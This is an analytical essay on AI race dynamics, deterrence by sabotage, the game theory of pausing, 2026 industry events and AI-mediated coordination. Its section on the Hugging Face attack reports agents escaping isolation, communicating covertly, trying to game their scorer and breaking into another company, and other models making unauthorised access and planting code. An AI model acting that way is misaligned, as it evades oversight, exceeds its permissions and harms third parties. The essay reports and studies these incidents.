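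The losses from war matter as much as the shift in power. If each side lost 60 in a war, as it might in a nuclear one, their combined losses would exceed the value of the prize, and no shift could make an attack worthwhile. AI that could shield a country from nuclear retaliation would therefore be especially destabilising. In the original example, if B's AI also let it fight later without losses, A could keep at most 40 in peace, and a fall of just over 10 points would be enough to make A attack.

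B could avoid the war by limiting its own progress. If A's chance of winning never fell below 0.5, A could keep up to 60 in peace and would gain nothing by fighting. B would then get at least 40, twice what it would get from war today. So B has a selfish reason to slow down, but A must be able to see that the limit is real. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks as in this kind of preventive war.

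Advanced AI could shift power so much that nobody could punish the leading state for breaking its promises. States usually keep treaties partly because breaking them would lose them trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those losses. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers it more than 50% likely that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. To make its promises credible, a leading state would therefore have to bind itself before it gained that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers several ways to do this, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow and changing the law on who may start a war. However, a government that can make such rules may also be able to change them later.

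### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In Fearon's argument, the rivals endanger only each other, but advanced AI might endanger both at once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks whether that shared danger could make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each state's interest. In its model, two states choose once whether to race or to pause and make the technology safe. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

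A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs each state C, so at W = 1 and C = 1 it is as much worse than a safe defeat as victory is better. Racing also makes a state faster. Evenly matched states have equal chances if they make the same choice, but in the model's main version a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. For evenly matched states and W = 1, the formulas give these payoffs:

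| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Lone racer | Lone pauser | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

A mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, because neither state then gains by racing if the other pauses. Each state still races if it expects the other to, unless C exceeds about 8.9. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7.

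They also fall, to about 0.8 and 2.2, if the model's measure of uncertainty doubles. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, however, one of the two states always builds it, and more uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict. The result therefore shows that states have less reason to hurry when luck largely decides the race, but not what they would do if they thought superintelligence might be impossible.

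When one state is far ahead, it may pause, but the race can still be unsafe because the weaker state is tempted to keep racing. A leader that would win 95% of the time if both states moved at the same pace pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C exceeds about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

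The model is a good argument against the view that self-interest always requires racing. It supports a narrower policy than a permanent ban, because two states that pause in the model still end up with a safe superintelligence, and one of them still wins. The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that neither state can watch the other and change course. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

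States also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are indirect evidence about C for the few people who would decide. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's September 2026 declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high W but provides little evidence about C.

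### Three dangers of an American race with China

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States would face three dangers if it drew China into a race for superintelligence: China might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Supporters of racing usually concentrate on the first.

Some of the ways AI could lead to war apply as much to modestly superhuman AI as to superintelligence. An AI race speeds up the automation of armed forces, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let AI decide when to launch so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI below the level of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy could deceive it. Hidden cyberattacks might also leave a country confident in forces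 that its opponent had already disabled.

Preventive war is less certain, even though Fearon's logic suggests it. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

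Fearon doubts that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every submarine or intercept every missile, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. They reply that even if he is right, leaders who wrongly fear a first strike could be quick to attack.

Haste increases the third danger, loss of control, because it leaves less time for alignment research and makes rivals less willing to share it. The least cautious state may also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If ten programmes each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

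Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing for superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to get there first, and they note that American technology companies benefit from claims that it is. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which does not fit an all-out race. Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, because a government that was racing might hide it. But if China is not racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, as happens in a security dilemma.

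They recommend that the United States put more effort into safety research and share the results, even without a treaty. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, for similar reasons, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival states that don't trust each other could threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. If the threat worked, no state would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open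 cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation would arise anyway, because no great power would let another prepare to dominate it. They want to make it orderly, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures for doing so. States would agree on a ladder of responses, discuss which developments they would not tolerate, make their projects more visible to one another, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panicked. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a purely voluntary halt, but think the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections and a means of enforcement.

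The plan depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains are fragile, and most laboratories have weak security.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

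1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence occurs. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work as described even if each step is more likely than not. Delaney also notes that the steps influence one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, and the United States may never race openly if it expects to have to back down.

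A state can sabotage a rival's AI project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI might go from improving itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology. Their reply is plausible for a large project that grows steadily, but less convincing for a sudden improvement in algorithms, which would not require new buildings that satellites could see.

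**Escalation.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States could also start with mild sabotage and leave time to negotiate. Delaney suggests that countries that want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals would not need missiles. But weaker security would also make the AI easier to steal, including for a rival that hopes to catch up.

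Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If there is any chance that sabotage will fail, a determined state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. In saying this, they largely concede that sabotage alone may delay a determined state without deterring it. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

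**Red lines.** Progress in AI is gradual, unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable. A state could add computing power little by little and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states treat fully autonomous AI research as the red line. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought the grid down.

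Ambiguity about what would trigger an attack works better when both sides agree that an act is hostile. Everyone recognises a blackout as damage, whereas a company that lets AI do more of its research may see only a productivity gain. Anthropic's model reportedly leads about a quarter of development tasks today. A rival could choose to attack at almost any point between that level and full autonomy, and the company's own government might not know that the company had reached that point.

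### The case for racing

People who want their country to race can concede that a race is dangerous but argue that losing would be worse and that restraint would not prevent the race. AI that did the work of police, soldiers and censors could make a dictatorship nearly impossible to overthrow, because its rulers would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. A dictatorship that led in AI could also spread this system abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner fears permanent totalitarian rule. According to Amadori and colleagues, Amodei has argued that democracies need better models than China's to prevail.

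The case for racing is stronger when a state doubts that its rival would keep an agreement. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with C = 1, a state whose rival races gets a payoff of 0.06 if it pauses and 0.28 if it races too. A government is right to refuse a deal if it is confident that its rival will cheat and that it would not find out in time.

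Aschenbrenner adds that a lead can make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, which would not be possible in a close race. The leading country could then use its stronger position to offer its rivals a deal, promising not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules.

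That offer faces the same commitment problem as B's. Once the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, nothing would force it to keep its promise. Its rivals would know this in advance, so they would have the strongest reason to attack before the lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a preventive war. They add that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

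A democracy that wins the race for powerful AI might still not stay free. Amadori and colleagues describe a possible "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides the government and the army, perhaps through a secret instruction an engineer has hidden in the system. The fear of authoritarian control is therefore a reason to limit who can direct powerful AI at home, as well as to stay ahead of a foreign dictatorship.

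Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone is and governments may miscalculate, and that faster development would shorten this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already causing developers to cut corners. In Fearon's terms, Kreps's proposal would shorten the time in which states misjudge one another. But faster progress also leaves less time to negotiate before the balance of power shifts, and in the example above, an expected shift was enough to cause war even though A and B had no secrets.

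The case for racing is strongest when AI gives its owner a useful but limited advantage. A government may reasonably want good cyber defences and competitive industries, and it can build them without trying to dominate other states. The case for rushing to superintelligence rests on much stronger assumptions, namely that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, that the winner could control it, and that rivals would not act first.

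### What each government believes about superintelligence

Whether a government sees a race depends on what it thinks AI will become. The three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues identify lead to different policies. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine sees a rival's large AI project as a threat to its existence, and wants to win the race or stop the rival's project. A government that accepts the extinction doctrine also sees its own project and its allies' projects as threats, so it has a reason to stop even if it is ahead, and to want everyone else to stop too. A government that holds the replacement view treats AI like other important industries. It wants strong companies and modern armed forces, but sees no need for a war or an exceptional treaty.

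Conflict is likely when rival states disagree about what AI can do. Suppose state B, which doubts that superintelligence is possible, builds huge data centres to make its factories more productive. State A, which believes in the dominance doctrine, thinks B is preparing to conquer it. If A sabotages the data centres, it will believe it acted in self-defence, while B will see an unprovoked attack on its economy. Amadori and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

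Delaney writes that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that such doubt makes preventive war less likely but also makes governments complacent about losing control of AI. The doubt can disappear quickly if a striking demonstration convinces a government that its rival is close to superintelligence. That government would then expect a large shift in power and have little time to negotiate.

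Amadori and colleagues conclude that states should start coordinating before they agree about superintelligence, because they may have lost the goodwill they need by the time the evidence settles the matter. A government that considers superintelligence impossible could, in principle, promise not to build it without giving anything up, but a limit that others could check would probably have to cover chips and data centres. The government wants these for ordinary purposes, so it would have to give up something useful to prevent a danger it does not believe in.

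## Do visible dangers lead rivals to cooperate?

An accident might persuade a sceptical government or company that AI is dangerous. This supports a hopeful argument about modestly superhuman AI. If AI improves gradually, the argument goes, it will cause accidents that people notice and survive. Those accidents will make people take the danger more seriously, and rivals who agree about the danger will be able to hold back together.

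The step from shared beliefs to joint restraint is harder than it looks. In the earlier example of two firms that would each lose 300 in a catastrophe, both raced because they thought the chances of catastrophe were a tenth of their real size. Suppose that accidents make both firms raise their estimates. Each then expects these payoffs:

| Estimated chances, as a share of the real ones | Both careful | Lone fast firm | Lone careful firm | Both fast | Game |
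|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.3 | 76.2 | 16.8 | 43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 46.5 | 61 | 4 | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 43.7 | 45.8 | −8.8 | −13 | Chicken |
| 100% | 43 | 42 | −12 | −20 | Care is best whatever the rival does |

Even if the firms raise their estimates fivefold, to half the real chances, each still does better by being fast. They choose care without an agreement only when their estimates reach about 97% of the real chances. But an agreement becomes much more valuable to them as their estimates rise. Each firm's expected gain if both are careful instead of fast grows from 6.3 at the lowest estimate to 31.5 at the 50% estimate. A moderately alarming accident should therefore lead to many calls for an agreement, but little restraint by any firm acting alone.

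### The July letter

Employees of the leading AI companies called for help with such an agreement in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it.

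The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "pacing", meaning deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping its development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

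John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. It can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

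The letter is weak evidence that accidents change beliefs. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company, and the news may have encouraged some people to sign. But the signatories gave the automation of research as their reason, and they did not mention an accident in their joint statement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and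 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments, while others refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents had misunderstood how the scoring worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

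The accident became visible partly by luck. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had got onto the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The managers who dealt with it did not understand the message board's significance, and the company resumed testing after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an internal security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. It says its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests.

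If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, outsiders might never have heard of them. OpenAI later invited independent investigators and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. But investigators who need an invitation have to consider whether they will get another. METR stands by its conclusions, though it acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

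Other companies had similar, less severe accidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after the company accidentally connected them to the internet during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

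### What companies did in August

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

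OpenAI showed more restraint than the example of the two firms would lead us to expect, but it also had private reasons. The agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so better security protected the company. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Another cause was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

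Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. It had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The ban on overtaking lets each driver slow down without losing position. Without a similar rule, OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic a chance to gain ground.

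AI companies found it easier to cooperate on defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in late August on a joint letter in which the companies predicted more frequent and complicated AI cyberattacks and pointed to new ways for defenders to fix weaknesses. A company benefits from better defences even if its rivals do nothing, so this cooperation is weak evidence that the same companies would slow down together.

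### The September call to slow down

On 8 September, Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). Amodei thought recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

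Amodei acknowledges that the attack is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But the essay warns that a later group of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet, which Amodei thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. It also warns against treating the attack as one company's failure, and urges every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them.

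This forecast assumes that alignment and safeguards will not improve enough to offset the agents' growing abilities. OpenAI's tests give some reason to question that. The model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT customers, so ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI already had those precautions and did not use them in its internal tests, which supports Amodei's point that companies need time to apply what they know.

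Amodei also explains why a slowdown makes more sense now than in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. From today's models, researchers can learn both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

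Amodei's only unilateral commitment for Anthropic was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. The rest of the plan depends on companies in democratic countries agreeing to joint limits, some of which would require government support for legal reasons, and then on an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. A serious accident had persuaded the head of a leading company to want a slowdown, but he still needed rivals to join in.

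Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. The attack cannot explain all of this support. Siegler notes that Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test the most capable models. His proposal appeared on 14 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* links the executives' statements to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that "we could all die in the immediate future" if progress did not slow.

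Governments were less receptive. TechRadar reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Beijing described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The essay had given China some reason for suspicion, because it described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world and presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. Even if China agreed about the danger, it would have little reason to join a plan that kept it in second place.

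Some observers doubted the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slower race might have reassured investors about costs. A slowdown would be just as useful if the motive were selfish, but the companies' support for it would be weaker evidence that the attack had changed their beliefs.

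### Whether development slowed

The best evidence about the speed of development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that the company's pace had doubled in a year, but this estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the increase ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

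Most of that year came before the September essay, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards, but it does show how large a deliberate slowdown would have to be to offset the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. At twice the old pace, a company could do nothing for six months and still make as much progress in a year as before. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November would offset less than a quarter of that gain, even if all its other work had also stopped.

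*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A break-in at another company, the accident that most alarmed the public, is hard to keep quiet. The July signatories worried most about acceleration, but outsiders may not notice even a doubling in the speed of research unless the company lets someone look.

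OpenAI's delay of Astra did not last long either, since the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Individual companies delayed particular projects, but these events are not evidence of a sustained slowdown across the industry.

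### Discoveries that rivals kept secret

Two rival companies showed restraint when their AI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

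Anthropic had behaved differently in July, when it openly described two new attacks on cryptographic methods. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those attacks did not affect any system in use. The company seems to have decided whether to publish or withhold based on the harm that publication could do.

Keeping the December discoveries secret was easier for the companies than slowing their research would be, because neither had much to gain by publishing. In a race to build better AI, a company that keeps going while its rival slows down can win the rival's customers. If a company that published first would gain 5 in prestige but lose 20 by exposing its own systems, it would be 15 worse off than if both stayed silent. If its rival had already published, the harm from exposure would already have happened, and the company could still gain a little prestige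 by publishing too. This is a stag hunt, so each company stays silent if it trusts the other to do so. The government could help by dealing with both companies.

The companies also had a remedy ready, because newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Secrecy therefore has to last only until banks, governments and others have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Nobody has a similar replacement for an AI system that might be misaligned, so a company that agreed to slow down could not know how long it would have to wait.

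Even this limited cooperation was untidy. In the week before the statement, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, and the National Security Agency called for an immediate upgrade of encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the seemingly mixed messages confused even security experts and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the government then issued coordinated statements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' conduct to their commitments in a White House accord.

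Anthropic and OpenAI did not agree to stop looking for weaknesses. They argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. People who oppose a slowdown in AI make a similar argument. Two companies had also found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others could find them too. Secrecy can give the companies time for repairs, but it probably won't keep the knowledge from others for long.

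### Three explanations of the year

Some people think accidents do work as warnings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot, and made sacrifices by pausing training, adding monitoring and delaying a model. The heads of the leading companies have publicly called for a slower pace, which hardly anyone could have expected before the summer. On this view, agreements take longer than a few months to reach.

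A more pessimistic explanation is that accidents lead to repairs and public statements without changing the overall pace. OpenAI improved its monitoring and began training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. Those changes make the same accident less likely to recur, but they also give the company grounds to resume. Christiano's worry about societies that fix small failures applies here, because each successful repair reduces the pressure for an agreement. This explanation fits the events from August to November better than the hopeful one, although three months is too short to rule out a later change.

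The harm may also have been too small to make governments act. Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry could dismiss an attack that injured nobody, but they could hardly ignore a week without banking or electricity. The size of the harm is not the only factor, though. In the cryptography case, the US government called for urgent upgrades before the weaknesses had caused any known damage. It could protect its own networks without China's consent and without giving China an advantage.

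A larger accident might therefore frighten governments without making them cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could work together to break into another organisation's systems. One government might respond by seeking limits on such agents, while another might want them for its own armed forces. In TechRadar, the security specialist John Strand argues that slowing down works only when each side expects the other to do the same. Even if an accident convinces both sides that AI is dangerous, each may still be unsure whether the other will slow down.

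## Can more capable AI help people coordinate?

More capable AI could plausibly remove some causes of failed cooperation, but it is much less likely to remove others. It could reduce doubt about what a rival will do, since that doubt is partly a lack of information and AI is good at gathering and sorting information. AI is also getting better at forecasting, drafting and negotiating. Some people therefore expect coordination problems to disappear as AI improves, because smarter parties would see the outcome they all prefer and find a way to reach it.

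| Cause of failure | Example | What AI could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about the world | Two firms underestimate the danger of a release | Better forecasts and tests | Belief in the forecast among people who profit from doubting it |
| Private information | A laboratory hides how far ahead it is | A mediator that keeps secrets | A reason to tell the mediator the truth |
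| Costly bargaining | Ten developers must agree on fifty terms | Fast drafting and a wide search for deals | A way to choose between deals that favour different parties |
| Inability to commit | A state's lead will grow after it signs | Cheaper monitoring, automatic penalties | Someone able to enforce the deal |
| Conflict of interest | Two firms want the same contract | Trades on other issues that leave both better off | Any solution, if there is nothing else to trade |

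Better forecasts help most when the parties are mistaken. The two firms that raced only because they underestimated the danger would not have done so if they had both believed an accurate forecast. But in the first worked example, with a loss of 100, both firms knew the true chances and still raced.

A contract would change that result if it required a firm that sped up alone to pay the other 20. That firm's payoff would fall from 62 to 42, and the careful firm's would rise from 8 to 28. Each firm would then do better by being careful, whether its rival was careful (47 against 42) or fast (28 against 20). AI could draft such a contract in seconds, but the firms would still need someone to detect any breach and collect the payment.

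### Tools for finding and keeping deals

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes six tools, roughly in order of difficulty. The easiest is fast facilitation, in which an AI interviews up to 300 people separately and revises a proposal until most of them find it acceptable. The next three are automated negotiation, cheap arbitration by neutral AI, and a service that introduces people who have reason to work together. The hardest two are automatic checks of an institution's public claims against its internal records, and confidential monitoring of whether the parties to a deal are keeping it.

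Automated negotiation would work like this:

1. Each party has an AI delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks about any preferences it is unsure of.
2. The delegate models how the negotiation is likely to go and chooses an approach that serves its own party.
3. A separate, neutral AI mediator talks to the delegates or to the people themselves. It can hear one side's secrets without passing them to the other.
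4. The mediator searches for deals that every side would like and proposes them to the delegates.
5. The delegates consult their parties on important points, then return with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more.

A more capable AI mediator could make bargaining much easier, but it would not make everyone honest. Suppose two companies could share a safety-testing centre that costs 100 and is worth 70 to company A and 60 to company B. The mediator asks each company what the centre is worth and splits the gain equally, so A pays 55, B pays 45 and each is 15 better off. If A claims that the centre is worth only 50, it pays 45 instead. If B also lies and says 45, the claims add up to only 95 and the mediator finds no deal, even though both companies would have gained from sharing the centre.

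Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems prevent a mediator from removing every reason to lie without also giving up many good deals. A careful design might still make lying rarely worthwhile. The security that high-stakes talks need does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to ensure that a delegate serves its owner's real interests instead of flattering the owner. Forethought suggests starting with small matters, such as the office temperature.

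### A mediator between two laboratories

*Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* applies the idea to two AI laboratories that would like to slow down together. Laboratory A is afraid to admit that it could accept a six-month pause, because Laboratory B could exploit the admission. If the talks failed, both would have revealed secrets without gaining anything.

The essay proposes running a language model inside a "trusted execution environment", hardware designed to stop even the computer's owner from seeing or altering what runs on it. Both laboratories first inspect the code and the model's instructions. Each then submits its true position in encrypted form, including how close it is to training a stronger model, which limits it would accept if others did, and how large a lead it would let a competitor have. The model outputs either the minimum conditions for a deal or a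 statement that no deal is possible. If no deal is possible, the system deletes everything and neither laboratory learns what prevented the deal.

The idea is untested, and Anthropic's Claude drafted much of the essay. The essay acknowledges that nothing in the system makes the laboratories keep their deal, that a laboratory could submit false limits to see how the system responds, and that a side that is good at hard bargaining may not want to give up its advantage. Neutrality is a particular problem because the laboratories that need a mediator also make the best models. OpenAI would be unlikely to trust Claude to mediate between itself and Anthropic, and inspecting the code would not reveal a bias that came from the model's training. The essay suggests running several models and requiring them to agree, which would help unless they shared the bias.

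An AI mediator that finds a deal between laboratories could be enough in a stag hunt, where each laboratory does best by cooperating as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each laboratory would still gain by breaking the deal.

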